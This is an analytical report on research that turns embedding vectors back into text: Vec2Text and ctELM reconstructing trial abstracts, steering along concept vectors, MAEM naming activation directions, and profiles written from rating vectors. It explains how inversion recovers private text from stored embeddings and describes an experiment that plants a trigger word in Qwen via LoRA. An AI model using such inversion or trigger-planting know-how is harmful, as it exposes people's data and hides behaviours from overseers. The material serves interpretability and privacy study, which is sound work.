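Nobody can try every possible text, so a search has to proceed in steps. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced Vec2Text, which does this with two models. The first turns e into a rough guess, which the program then embeds. The second, called the corrector, takes e, the guess's vector, the difference between the two vectors, and the words of the guess, and writes a new version. The program embeds that version and repeats the correction for up to 50 rounds. In the strongest setting, it considers several candidates in each round and keeps those with embeddings closest to e.

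One of their examples is a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass, born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess gives his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen and has a cosine of 0.85 with the target. The second gives 18 August 1954 in Egeland, and its cosine is 0.99 even though the birthday and birthplace are still wrong. The third is right except for a comma, and the fourth is exact.

For Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens, the strongest setting recovered 92 per cent exactly. Without corrections, the method recovered none exactly, although the average cosine similarity was already 0.91. Longer texts are much harder to recover. For passages of about 81 tokens and an OpenAI embedding model, exact recovery fell to 8 per cent. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results and found that each Vec2Text model works best on texts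 of the length it was trained on. On a biomedical collection with texts of about 127 tokens, they measured an overlap with the original wording of 8.6 out of 100, compared with the 22.8 that Morris and colleagues had measured.

### ctELM against Vec2Text

The abstracts in PubMed 200K RCT average 304 tokens, and the published Vec2Text models were trained on at most 128. Ondov and colleagues therefore tried four versions of Vec2Text. The published model scored 0.70 in semantic consistency. Further training on trial abstracts, with the limit raised to 512 tokens, brought the score to 0.77. In the other two versions, they embedded and inverted each section separately, then joined the results. These versions scored 0.82 with or without further training, compared with 0.87 for the best ctELM.

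The section-by-section versions have the advantage of receiving several vectors for each abstract, while ctELM receives one. But ctELM uses a much larger model. Llama has 8 billion parameters, and Vec2Text's two models have about 235 million each. When Ondov and colleagues built ctELM on Google's Gemma 3 instead, its score for abstracts fell to 0.79 with 4 billion parameters and 0.76 with 1 billion. Both scores are below the best Vec2Text score, so Llama's size probably accounts for much of ctELM's lead.

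The two systems also used different embeddings. Vec2Text worked from the vectors of GTR-base, an older model with 768 numbers per text, while the definition of semantic consistency uses ctELM's embedding model. If that model also scored Vec2Text's output, Vec2Text corrected its guesses in one space and was scored in another. If GTR-base did the scoring, the two systems' cosine scores are on different scales. Ondov and colleagues concede that Vec2Text is not a perfect baseline. Their result is good evidence that ctELM handles long abstracts better than the available versions of Vec2Text, but it doesn't establish that writing a text in one pass is better than guessing and correcting. A corrector as large as Llama might well do better than either system.

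Ondov and colleagues also used G-Eval, in which a language model grades texts against written criteria, to score the output's fluency and whether it described the same trial as the original. The cheaper version of ctELM scored 0.92 for fluency and 0.34 for describing the same trial, while the best Vec2Text scored 0.29 and 0.26. ctELM's large improvement was therefore in fluency. Some of Vec2Text's output was close to gibberish, with phrases such as "cumulative femur relapse", yet its semantic consistency was still 0.82.

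### Wrong drugs and wrong numbers

A G-Eval score of 0.34 is low for texts with a cosine of 0.86, though it doesn't mean that a third of the trials were right. To find the errors, Ondov and colleagues read 25 outputs from each system. ctELM turned tropisetron into granisetron, a related drug against nausea, and the antibiotic telithromycin into clarithromycin. A trial with 463 patients became one with 1,000, and "176 eyes of 152 patients" became 100 eyes of 50 patients. In a trial that compared three groups, one group was left out. Their list of errors for the two systems also includes missing statistical results, and "daily interruption of sedation" shortened to "daily sedation", which is nearly the opposite treatment. They don't count how often each kind of error occurred.

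Most of these errors, especially the wrong numbers, would hardly lower semantic consistency. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15 per cent of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The right answer had the higher cosine with the question 54 per cent of the time, when chance would be 50. The figure was 51 per cent for models of the same broad type as bge-large, but the study did not test bge-large itself, and its sentences were about finance. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) reports that in 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers followed their spelling more than their value.

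The vectors may still contain the numbers. Vec2Text recovered Nabo Gass's date of birth, which no model could have guessed from the rest of the sentence. A good enough decoder can recover a detail even when it shifts the vector so slightly that cosine similarities barely change. ctELM also samples its words, so it may write granisetron even when it gives tropisetron the higher probability.

Exact recovery is therefore strong evidence that the vector contained the details, provided they could not have been guessed. Failure is weak evidence that the details were missing, since a larger model or more rounds of correction might recover them. If a fluent abstract gets the disease and the class of drug right, that is evidence only that the vector contained those broad features. The exact drug, the dose and the result still need checking against the source.

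Even the broad features need a control. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied Vec2Text to short texts and newer commercial embeddings. On ordinary prose, the reconstructions scored above 87 out of 100 for similarity, while exact matches ranged from 8 to 47 per cent. They point out that without a run on missing or shuffled vectors, such scores don't distinguish what came from the vector from what the decoder would have written anyway. Ondov and colleagues report no such run for ctELM either.

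### Trials that nobody ran

Ondov and colleagues averaged the vectors of random pairs of test abstracts and asked ctELM to write the abstract of the trial at each midpoint. These midpoints have no source text to check against, so semantic consistency was measured against the averaged vector. It was 0.82, compared with 0.86 for real trials.

A score of 0.82 is easier to reach than the small loss suggests. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of c, each has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with their average. For c = 0.5 this is about 0.87. A model that copied one of the two abstracts would therefore reach 0.82 whenever c was at least 0.34. Two reports of clinical trials could easily be that similar, so the score can't distinguish a blend of the two abstracts from a copy of one.

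The examples do look like blends. One started with a trial of cognitive behavioural therapy for depressed adolescents and a trial of pharmacists managing high blood pressure. ctELM produced a cognitive behavioural programme to help patients with poorly controlled blood pressure take their medicine and feel less depressed.

To test whether the hypothetical trials were plausible, two of the paper's own authors, both with medical degrees, each saw pairs of abstracts and tried to pick the real one. They mistook ctELM's abstract for the real one in 22 of 50 pairs, or 44 per cent, where guessing would give about 50 per cent. They made that mistake with Vec2Text in only one of 50 pairs, though it had the easier task of rebuilding real abstracts. With only 50 pairs, the true rate for ctELM could be anywhere from about 30 to 58 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o, given the same task, made the mistake 40 per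 cent of the time with the hypothetical trials and 39 per cent with ctELM's versions of real ones.

These rates measure whether a text resembles a trial report, and a language model that ignored the vector might do just as well. A text can also resemble a trial report without making medical sense. In another published example, ctELM describes a vector that lies between a study of how opioids affect the bladder and one on indigestion. Its text reports that patients with constipation do better after an injection of diamorphine than after a drug for cramps, but diamorphine is an opioid, and constipation is a well-known side effect of opioids.

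## Concept vectors put into words

The midpoint between the embeddings of two trials is a vector that was not computed from any text. Researchers can make many more such vectors by moving a real item's embedding along a concept vector, for example by moving a war film's embedding towards "funny". A language model that takes vectors as input can then describe the result.

Describing an item that has been moved along a direction is a different task from finding out what an unfamiliar direction means, such as one learned by a sparse autoencoder. In the experiments with films and clinical trials, the researchers started with a known concept and fitted a direction to it. Tennenholtz and colleagues fitted directions to tags such as "funny", and Ondov and colleagues fitted one to trials in men and trials in women. ELM and ctELM then described a film or a trial after it had moved along the direction,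 but neither team asked its model what the direction itself meant.

### Learning "funny" from tags

MovieLens users can tag films in their own words, such as "funny", "sci-fi" or "zombies". In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) developed a procedure for learning concept vectors from these tags, which Tennenholtz's team later followed. Göpfert's team started with 465,000 instances of a user tagging a film, and with film embeddings computed only from ratings. Most tags are rare, so they kept only 164 common ones.

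Tags give positive examples but no negative ones. A user who hasn't tagged a film "funny" may not have found it funny, or may not have bothered to add the tag. Göpfert and colleagues therefore count a film as a negative example only if the user gave it another tag and has used "funny" on at least one other film.

The simplest method pools the examples from all users and fits a linear classifier, which treats any disagreement between users as noise. But two people may agree that one film is funnier than another and still disagree about whether either deserves the tag. A second method allows for this by comparing films only within each user's own tags. It pairs each film i that she tagged "funny" with each film j that she tagged only with other words, and looks for the vector v that minimises

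Σ log(1 + exp(−v · (xᵢ − xⱼ))) + (λ/2) ‖v‖²

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the film vectors and the sum runs over all pairs from all users. A pair adds about 0.13 to the loss if the "funny" film scores 2 points higher, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

On new data, the vectors from the second method ordered 80 per cent of pairs correctly, averaged over the tags, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The average includes 90.5 per cent for "sci-fi" and 77.5 per cent for "funny". Göpfert and colleagues also added an artificial tag for films released in an odd year, which should have nothing to do with taste. Its vector ordered 50.5 per cent of pairs correctly, so the procedure doesn't find a direction for just any label.

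A film attribute can be objective, subjective in degree, or subjective in sense. It is objective if users largely agree about which films have it. It is subjective in degree if they agree on how to rank the films by it but draw the line in different places, as they might with "violent". It is subjective in sense if they mean different things by the word, as when one user may call slapstick "funny" and another only dry political satire.

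Comparing films within each user accounts for differences in degree, but differences in sense need more than one vector. Göpfert and colleagues divide the users into groups, fit a vector to each group, move each user to the group whose vector best fits that user's tags, and repeat. To test this, they merged the tags "parody", "satire" and "dark humor" into a single tag, with each user contributing only one of the three. One vector ordered 70.5 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 87.4 per cent for separate group vectors. But the same procedure raised the score for odd years from 50.5 to 59.3 per cent, so part of the gain is overfitting.

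Comparisons with people who hadn't supplied the tags were less encouraging. In an existing dataset, 100 raters had compared popular films on attributes such as "violent" or "cheesy". For the 36 attributes that were also common tags, the vectors from the second method had a rank correlation of only 0.20 with the raters' judgements, which means they agreed on about 60 per cent of comparisons when large differences are counted twice. Vectors trained on other raters' comparisons reached 0.52, or about 76 per cent, over the full set of 60 attributes. A vector learned from tags can therefore predict tags quite well but be only a rough guide to what other people mean by the word.

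For ELM, Tennenholtz and colleagues fitted one linear vector per concept, so slapstick and satire share a direction. They don't report how accurate these vectors were. The figures above come from vectors built from ratings, whereas ELM's film vectors come from plots and reviews. Humor may well be clearer in ELM's vectors, since reviewers often call a film funny. But the direction could then partly represent praise for the jokes, not only jokes in the plot.

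### One step along a direction

Take a film at x = (0.2, 0.6) and let the concept vector for "funny" be v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A step of α = 0.5 gives

x + αv = (0.2 + 0.3, 0.6 + 0.4) = (0.5, 1.0)

The film's score for "funny", its dot product with v, rises from 0.60 to 1.10. ELM then describes (0.5, 1.0) as if it were the vector of a real film.

The score always rises by exactly α because v has length 1. The same is true of any unit vector, including a random one, so evidence that v means "funny" has to come from the text rather than from the higher score.

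The same step also changes the film's score for any other concept whose vector isn't at right angles to v. If the vector for "suitable for children" is (0.8, 0.6), the film's score for that concept rises from 0.52 to 1.00, almost as much as its score for "funny". The two concepts are entangled, so an accurate description of the moved film should mention both.

### Films between and beyond real ones

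Before moving film vectors along concept vectors, Tennenholtz and colleagues tested ELM on blends of two films. They averaged the vector of *Forrest Gump* with those of films from the training set, one at a time, and asked ELM to write summaries, reviews, pitches and other texts about each blend. For comparison, they gave PaLM 2-L and OpenAI's GPT-4 the titles of the two films and an example written by ELM to imitate. They then converted all the texts back into vectors and found that ELM's were clearly closer to the averaged vector.

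The comparison favours ELM, because it was the only model that received the target vector. It had also trained on vectors from the same space, including the vector for the film paired with *Forrest Gump*. The result shows that the vector helps a model write text for a particular point in the space, but not that ELM's blends are better stories or that a text-only model couldn't reach the target with more help. A fairer comparison would give the text-only model the plots and reviews behind both vectors, have it write several blends, and keep the one whose embedding is closest to the midpoint.

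The published blends contain recognisable parts of both films. For *I, Robot* and *Forrest Gump*, ELM generates a plot in which a kind, naive man in a small South Carolina town repairs a damaged robot and goes on the run with it from a government agent. The man is named Charlie Baileygates, like Jim Carrey's character in *Me, Myself & Irene*, so the name probably came from the language model's training data and not from the averaged vector. For *Inglourious Basterds* and *Forrest Gump*, ELM generates a list of five good characteristics. Two are specific to the blend: a man with a low IQ who achieves great things, and a strong anti-war message. The other three are good acting, cinematography and twists, which could describe many films.

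When Tennenholtz and colleagues moved film embeddings along concept vectors, semantic consistency generally fell as the steps got longer. They attribute this to long steps leaving the region where real films lie. This is plausible, because there may be no text whose embedding lies far out along "funny", in which case no description could match the target.

Semantic consistency would also decline if the model ignored the step. Suppose the film's vector has length 1 and the concept vector is at right angles to it. If ELM described the original film perfectly and ignored the step, the cosine between its text and the moved vector would be 1/√(1 + α²) for a step of size α, which is 0.89 for a step of 0.5 and 0.71 for a step of 1. Semantic consistency alone therefore can't show that the film became funnier.

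The obvious check is to have people compare ELM's descriptions before and after the step, but Tennenholtz and colleagues report no such ratings. Their raters did score a task called "funnier", at 0.68 for whether the new version was in fact funnier. In that task, though, the prompt asked for a funnier version and the film's vector stayed where it was. (They also moved the vectors of users, and there consistency rose with longer steps.)

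### Age and sex in clinical trials

Ondov and colleagues chose concepts that are easier to check, such as patients' sex and age. An abstract usually states both, whereas readers can disagree about whether a plot is funny.

To find a direction for sex, the researchers collected 25 reports of trials in men or boys and 25 of trials in women or girls, leaving out conditions and operations specific to one sex. GPT-4o then rewrote each abstract with the sex reversed, and the researchers checked the rewrites by hand. For age, they did the same with trials in children and trials in people over 65, leaving out topics such as schools and dementia. For each concept, they fitted the vector to the 100 abstracts with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups.

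The rewritten abstracts help separate sex from other differences between the trials. If the men's trials happened to include more heart disease, a direction fitted only to real abstracts would mix sex with heart disease. With the rewritten versions added, every trial appears once on each side, with the same disease and treatment. The fit itself still proves little, because a flat boundary in 1,024 dimensions can separate 100 points under almost any labelling. The evidence has to come from the text ctELM generates.

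Researchers testing ctELM added α times the concept vector to the embeddings of trials limited to one sex or one age group, then rescaled the result to length 1. ctELM wrote an abstract for each new vector, and GPT-4o extracted the patients' sex or average age from the abstract. The change in sex or age was complete at an α of about 1 or −1, depending on the direction.

With smaller steps, some abstracts described only men, some only women, and some were neutral, meaning they included both sexes or didn't mention sex. Similarly, some trials had patients between childhood and old age, while others stayed at one extreme or the other. Some of the intermediate ages may be less meaningful than they look, because GPT-4o was instructed to average any age range in an abstract, so a trial open to everyone from 8 to 80 would count as a trial in patients of 44.

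The steps worked both ways, from men to women and from women to men, which is good evidence that ctELM responds to the directions. If it wrote about elderly women whenever a vector was unfamiliar, steps in the opposite direction would not have produced men and children.

It is less clear what else changed, because GPT-4o extracted only the sex or the age. The drug, the disease or the number of patients could have changed too. Semantic consistency stayed fairly high but dropped somewhat once the change of subjects was complete. When GPT-4o had to tell real abstracts from generated ones, it mistook ctELM's abstract for the real one 38 per cent of the time after a step along sex and 40 per cent after a step along age, about as often as without a step. This test used steps of only 0.5, though, so it doesn't show that the abstracts stay plausible when the change is complete.

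A step of 1 may change other things too. If the concept vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the original embedding, the step turns the embedding by 45 degrees. Its cosine with the original is then 0.71, while ctELM's ordinary reconstructions average 0.86. Swapping "men" for "women" in an abstract would probably move its embedding much less than that.

### Naming a direction without a label

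To name an unknown direction, an analyst can collect the examples that score highest on it and summarise what they have in common. With films, she would compute each film's dot product with the direction and give the highest-scoring films to a language model. The model needs no special training, but the collection of films limits what she can find. If the collection has no good examples of the concept, the highest-scoring films will be ones that score moderately well for other reasons.

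She can also give the direction itself to a model trained to read vectors. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, compared both approaches on directions in the activations of the language model Qwen3.6-27B. They trained a copy of Qwen to take in a direction v and write a short passage x that activates it strongly. An unmodified copy then reads the passage, and the score is

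s(v, x) = max cos(v, hₜ(x))

where hₜ(x) is the activation at token t and the maximum runs over the tokens of the passage. They call the trained copy a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). It first learned from pairs of directions and matching texts, and then from reinforcement learning with this score as the reward.

The score resembles semantic consistency, and a model rewarded for either may find odd phrases that score well but mean little. De Schamphelaere and colleagues checked for this with an independent language model, which gave MAEM's passages slightly higher probability than the human text whose activations they were meant to match, so the passages aren't gibberish.

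Their main test used steering vectors, which push a model's output towards some concept when added to its activations. They built 334 of these by subtracting the average activation for texts without a concept from the average for texts with it. They trained another 119 to produce particular behaviours. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol was then given eight texts for each vector and had to choose the right concept from a list of ten, so random guessing would score 0.10.

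| What the judge saw | 334 text concepts | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Passages written by MAEM | 0.958 | 0.837 |
| Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder | 0.928 | 0.857 |
| Summary of the tokens most linked to the direction | 0.853 | 0.714 |
| Highest-scoring passages from 10 million tokens of web text | 0.614 | 0.513 |
| Passages from Qwen without the training | 0.195 | 0.132 |
| MAEM's passages for a different direction | 0.000 | 0.040 |

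The natural language autoencoder also takes the direction itself as input, but describes it in words instead of writing examples. Both trained models did much better than the search through web text. The last row shows that MAEM's passages are specific to their direction. If they were vague enough to suit any concept, passages for the wrong direction would have scored about as well as passages for the right one.

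Choosing from ten concepts is easier than naming a direction without a list. The correct answer is also just the label of the texts used to build the vector. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the two sets of texts behind a steering vector often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the concept, so the direction may encode these differences too. A judge who picks "funny" from the list would be marked correct even if the direction also encoded short sentences.

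De Schamphelaere and colleagues also tested MAEM on directions whose meaning they knew because they had built them. They used rank-1 LoRA corrections, which depend on a single direction in the input, to make Qwen produce certain phrases after a trigger such as the word "Norway". When MAEM was given the direction that detects the trigger, 69 per cent of its passages named the right word, compared with 49 per cent for the corpus search. These figures count only whichever sign of the direction worked better. Over both signs, MAEM's figure falls to 35 per cent. MAEM never named the trigger when it was a three-digit code.

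The corpus search was better in one respect, because a language model described the entries of a sparse autoencoder better from passages of real text than from MAEM's passages. This may be because MAEM's passages are less varied, and a description needs to cover the whole range of texts that activate an entry. So a model that takes the direction as input is a good way to find examples when a corpus has few, but it doesn't replace the corpus.

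### Three explanations for a funnier plot

Suppose ELM's plot for a film gets funnier after a step along "funny". There are three possible explanations, each with different predictions for other tests. The direction may represent humour, as its label implies. It may mix humour with another attribute, such as suitability for children. Or the step may have taken the vector so far from any real film that ELM writes a default plot, such as a cheerful family adventure, as it would for any unfamiliar vector.

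| Test | "Funny" is right | Entangled with "suitable for children" | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally long step in a random direction | No funnier | No funnier | Also funnier |
| Step along an unrelated concept, such as "set in space" | No funnier | No funnier | Also funnier |
| Step backwards along "funny" | Less funny | Less funny and less suitable for children | Also funnier |
| Ratings of other attributes after the "funny" step | Little change | Much more suitable for children | Same changes after any long step |

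If a direction labelled "humour" is entangled with suitability for children, ELM describes it accurately by writing a plot that shows both, and the mistake is in the label. A reader who sees only that the plot got funnier won't notice the mistake.

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost all the directions that distinguish one film from another, so a step along it may leave the region of real films sooner than an equal step along a concept vector. A vector fitted to shuffled tags, or the difference between two randomly chosen films, is a better comparison.

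Neither Tennenholtz and colleagues nor Ondov and colleagues report steps along random directions or unrelated concepts. Ondov's team could have tested an unrelated concept with their existing vectors, by checking whether a step along age changes the patients' sex. Their steps in both directions are evidence against habit, but not against entanglement. Some other studies include related controls. Göpfert and colleagues' odd-year tag tests whether the fitting procedure invents concepts, and the passages for a different direction in De Schamphelaere's experiment test whether the text depends on the vector. Neither control shows what else changes when an item moves.

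For clinical trials, the rewritten abstracts offer a direct way to measure how far a step along a concept vector overshoots or drifts into other attributes. When GPT-4o changes a trial in men into a trial in women, the embedding of the new text shows where a step along sex should end. The distance between that point and the original trial's embedding after the step would measure the error before ctELM generates any text.

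## User preferences read from rating vectors

In a film recommender, matrix factorisation computes a user's vector from ratings alone, without any text. The film and trial vectors described so far came from plots, reviews and abstracts, so a model that turned them into prose was recovering something close to the source. A user's vector can reflect a taste for comedy only because people who like one comedy tend to like others, which places comedies and their fans near each other in the space.

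A language model that reads a rating vector has to learn from its training examples which words describe which part of the space. The profile it writes is also harder to check, because no encoder turns text into a rating vector, so nobody can re-encode the profile and measure its cosine similarity to the original. There is also no reference text for a person's taste, as there is for a film's plot.

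Tennenholtz and colleagues trained a second ELM for this task alone. They trained it on 80 per cent of the data from MovieLens users and tested it on the rest.

### Ten films and ten bullet points

To create the training profiles, the researchers picked five films each user had rated highly and five the user had rated poorly. They then asked PaLM 2-L for ten bullet points about a viewer with those likes and dislikes. ELM received the user's vector in place of the ten titles and learned to reproduce the profile.

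In the published example, the viewer likes *Catch Me If You Can*, *Cellular*, *National Treasure*, *Die Hard 2* and *The Matrix*, and dislikes five other films, including *Predator*. PaLM 2-L's profile of the viewer has nine points. The first, that the viewer enjoys fast, action-packed films, is informative, but others would apply to almost anyone, such as liking strong plots and disliking boring films. The claim that the viewer avoids films that are too violent is hard to reconcile with their liking *Die Hard 2*.

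MovieLens users have rated about 154 films each on average. A user's vector depends on all of these ratings, but PaLM 2-L wrote the training profile from only ten. With a different ten, it might have written a noticeably different profile for the same vector. ELM isn't told which ten films the researchers drew, so it learns to make each statement about as often as PaLM 2-L makes it about users with similar vectors. This averages out the effect of which films were drawn, and ELM's profile could even fit a user better than the training profile does. But it also favours statements that suit nearly everyone, because those are the least likely to be wrong.

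### Ranking films from a profile

The main test is behavioural consistency, which measures how well a profile predicts the user's ratings. A text-based ranker (the encoder from the film experiments) computes a vector for the profile and one for each film, then orders the films by similarity to the profile. Suppose a user's true ranks for five films are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the ranker ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4. Four films are one place off, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

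For MovieLens users, however, Tennenholtz and colleagues report a different score, the normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives most weight to the top of the list. In a common version, a film with rating r at position k contributes

(2^r − 1) / log₂(k + 1)

and the NDCG is the total for the ranker's order divided by the total for the ideal order. If the five films have ratings of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the order above scores 0.87. A random order would score 0.74 on average, and the exact reverse of the true order would still score 0.54, although its rank correlation is −1. An NDCG therefore means little without a baseline.

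One of the paper's two baselines rates the films at random, and the other ranks them from PaLM 2-L's training profiles. The paper plots the scores for ELM and both baselines as lines in a chart, without giving the numbers, and describes ELM's profiles as behaviourally consistent.

The random baseline is easy to beat. Some films get high ratings from nearly everyone, and a stock profile of a viewer who likes strong plots and good acting might lead the ranker to place those films near the top for any user. The training profiles are a better reference because they indicate how well the ranker can perform with this kind of text, but they contain many of the same stock phrases.

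A more informative control is a different user's profile. *Restoring Collaborative Signals in Semantic-ID Generative Recommendation via Personalized Natural Language* (2026) used this control in a recommender that turns a written description of the user into a query. The right user's query did better than another user's by 8.3 percentile points in the ranking, a difference the paper calls real but modest. ELM's profiles were not tested this way.

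ELM's NDCG scores also use the ratings that matrix factorisation predicts rather than the ratings users gave. This avoids the problem of films a user never rated, but if the predictions are wrong for a user, a profile can match them perfectly and still misdescribe that person.

Tennenholtz and colleagues used the same score for imaginary users, whose vectors they made by averaging those of two random users. As with the blended films, only ELM received the averaged vector. PaLM 2-L and GPT-4 had to blend the two users' training profiles instead, and their results were clearly less consistent than ELM's.

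### A user pushed towards comedy

Users and films share one space in matrix factorisation, so a concept vector learned from tagged films also applies to users. Adding α times the concept vector v to a user's vector p changes the predicted affinity for a film q to

(p + αv) · q = p · q + α(v · q)

The term p · q reflects the user's own taste, while α(v · q) is the same for every user. The user at (0.9, −0.3) from the first example in this report has a predicted affinity of 0.84 for the film at (1.0, 0.2) and −0.48 for the film at (−0.2, 1.0). If "funny" is the direction (0, 1), a step of 2 in that direction raises these to 1.24 and 1.52, so the funnier film now ranks higher. With very long steps, every user's ranking approaches the same list, ordered from the funniest film to the least funny.

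Tennenholtz and colleagues found that behavioural consistency rose as the steps got longer. They suggest this is because extreme tastes are easier to predict, and the formula supports that explanation. After a long step, the ranker needs little more from the profile than the word "funny". A fixed profile that called every user a fan of funny films would also score higher after longer steps, so the rise isn't evidence that ELM describes individual people better.

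In the published example, the user's training profile mentions foreign films, dark and suspenseful films, and a dislike of comedy. ELM's profile after the step includes a liking for films with a lot of humour. But PaLM 2-L generated the training profile, and the paper doesn't print ELM's own profile of the user before the step, so some of the change may be unrelated to the step. Seven of the nine statements in the new profile, including the one about humour, have close counterparts in PaLM 2-L's profile of the *Matrix* fan.

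### Clothing reviews and invented traits

Tennenholtz and colleagues repeated the work on Amazon's clothing, shoes and jewellery data, which contains 5.7 million reviews of 1.5 million products. Five of the six tasks concern a product: a description, an endorsement, and a positive, a negative and a neutral review. In the sixth, ELM writes a user profile from a rating vector. PaLM 2-L wrote the target profiles from the users' own positive and negative reviews.

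On test data, ELM's profiles had a rank correlation of 0.87 for behavioural consistency. Raters gave them 0.84 for consistency with the user, 0.77 for coherence and 0.75 for quality. Their semantic consistency score of 0.89 compares them with PaLM 2-L's target profiles, not with the users' vectors.

Raters also scored some of Amazon's real texts as a baseline for the product tasks. They rated ELM's positive reviews slightly more plausible for the product than the real ones (0.91 against 0.85). The paper reports no such baseline for profiles.

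Agreement can also be high when the source description is wrong. One published rating form is for a women's watch with a leopard-pattern strap, but both descriptions on it are of a men's wallet. Presumably one came from Amazon and the other from ELM. If so, Amazon's data had the wrong description, and ELM reproduced the error from the product's vector.

The published training profiles have a similar problem. One concerns a buyer with a large head who is pleased with a soft hat. The same review appears twice, once as the positive review and once as the negative one. Five of the ten statements in the profile follow from it. According to the other five, the user

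- is a woman;
- wears women's size 11/12 or men's size 10 shoes;
- doesn't want to wear socks in the summer;
- doesn't want the trouble of getting the right shoe size;
- thinks the shoes look great.

The shoe size is so specific that PaLM 2-L may have taken it from a shoe review that the paper omits. If not, it made up half the profile. In a milder but clearer case, PaLM 2-L wrote from two short shoe reviews that the user isn't afraid to try new brands and probably buys from trusted retailers, though neither review mentions these things.

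ELM invents details to fill gaps in a user profile, as it does with film plots, but in a profile these details are personal traits. If 80 per cent of the training profiles near a certain vector describe the user as a woman, ELM will describe any user with a similar vector as a woman about 80 per cent of the time, including men. The reader sees only "The user is a woman" and can't tell that this is a guess based on other people.

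The guess may often be right, since men and women mostly buy different clothes. But behavioural consistency is a poor test of its accuracy, because a wrong shoe size would hardly change how a ranker orders watches and dresses. A company that wanted to rely on such traits would have to check each one against users' own reports and compare its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. Until then, it would be safer to leave traits such as sex, age or health out of the profiles.

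### The person and the recommender

A profile that matches the recommender's calculations may still describe the person's history poorly. In *RecExplainer*, Lei, Lian and colleagues (2023) trained three versions of Vicuna-7B, an open language model, to explain a recommender called SASRec, which computes a user's vector from the sequence of items the user has bought. One version received the titles of the user's past purchases, one received the user's vector through an adapter, and one received both. All three learned to predict what SASRec would recommend rather than what the user bought next.

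The table shows results for Amazon video games. GPT-4 scored the explanations from 0 to 3, and gave 0 whenever the model was wrong about whether SASRec would recommend the item.

| Input | SASRec's top choice is among five suggestions | Agrees with SASRec on like or dislike | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles, no extra training | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2.07 |
| Titles | 0.75 | 0.84 | 2.32 |
| User vector | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.67 |
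| Both | 0.81 | 0.92 | 2.52 |

The version that read only the vector was the best at predicting what SASRec would recommend and the worst at explaining its predictions. Its explanations were worse even than those of the model with no extra training, which was only guessing at the recommendations. The pattern was the same for films and for the games store Steam, and human raters ranked the versions in the same order on a sample of 120 games cases.

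Lei and colleagues found that this was because the explanations often named purchases the user had never made. One user had bought an Xbox charging kit, two adapters and a Wii U console. The version given only the vector correctly predicted that SASRec wouldn't recommend the shooting game *Far Cry 2*, but it based its explanation on two controllers and a keyboard that weren't in the user's history. It named the wrong products, though of roughly the right kind, much as ctELM replaced drugs with related ones. When the researchers asked it to list users' past purchases, it recovered only 7 to 12 per cent of the titles, depending on the dataset.

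They attribute this to compressing the history into one vector. That is plausible, although a better decoder might recover more. Their results suggest giving the model both inputs when the history is available, since the version with both produced the best explanations on all three datasets.

*FACE* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a user's vector in words without retraining a language model. A small network splits the vector into 16 parts and matches each part to the nearest word in a language model's vocabulary. The network learns to rebuild the original vector from the matched parts and to make the 16 words agree with a written summary of the user. In the last stage, the recommender trains along with this network, which changes the user vectors. The words therefore describe vectors that contain some information from text as well as from ratings.

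In a small test of 40 Amazon users, a language model wrote explanations of why each user would have chosen four items, only one of which the user had actually chosen. Ten people ranked the explanations by how reliable they seemed. The explanation for the chosen item had an average rank of 1.915 when it was based on the 16 words and 1.935 when it was based on a one-paragraph profile written from text. Random guessing would give 2.5. The difference between the two averages is too small to show that either method works better.

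### Profiles written from a user's history

To give people control over their recommendations, a company can have a language model write a profile from the user's history and then base recommendations on that profile. Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) proposed such systems in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, with profiles short and clear enough for the user to review and edit. In ELM, the recommender instead works from the vector, so a user who deletes "dislikes comedies" from an ELM profile will get the same films as before.

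*Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles* (Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model summarises a user's reviews, and a second model predicts the user's rating of an item from the summary and the item's title. The predictions were about as accurate as those of common recommenders.

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, confirmed the accuracy but found that editing the profile had almost no effect on which films ranked highest. They changed a profile from romantic comedies to crime and mystery thrillers, then had the model rate 330 films, split equally among romance, action and crime. The average predicted rating rose by 0.07 stars, with no reliable difference between the genres. The share of crime films in the top 50 rose from 28 to 30 per cent.

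The model had learned to predict something close to

rating = how generously this user rates + how highly people rate this film

The particular match between user and film accounted for only 16 per cent of the variation in predictions. Mamie and van den Bergh trace this to the training data, where every example is an item the user had chosen and reviewed. The data never paired a romance fan with a crime film they would have avoided, so training did little to teach the model which films suit which people.

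Another test supports this explanation. The researchers took one film a user had liked and ranked it among 99 films the user had never rated. With titles and descriptions, the profile model put the liked film at the 51st percentile on average, no better than chance. Ranking films by popularity put it at the 70th, and a matrix factorisation model trained to rank films put it at the 81st. Mamie and van den Bergh expect that training the profile model to rank films would make edits work, but they haven't tried it.

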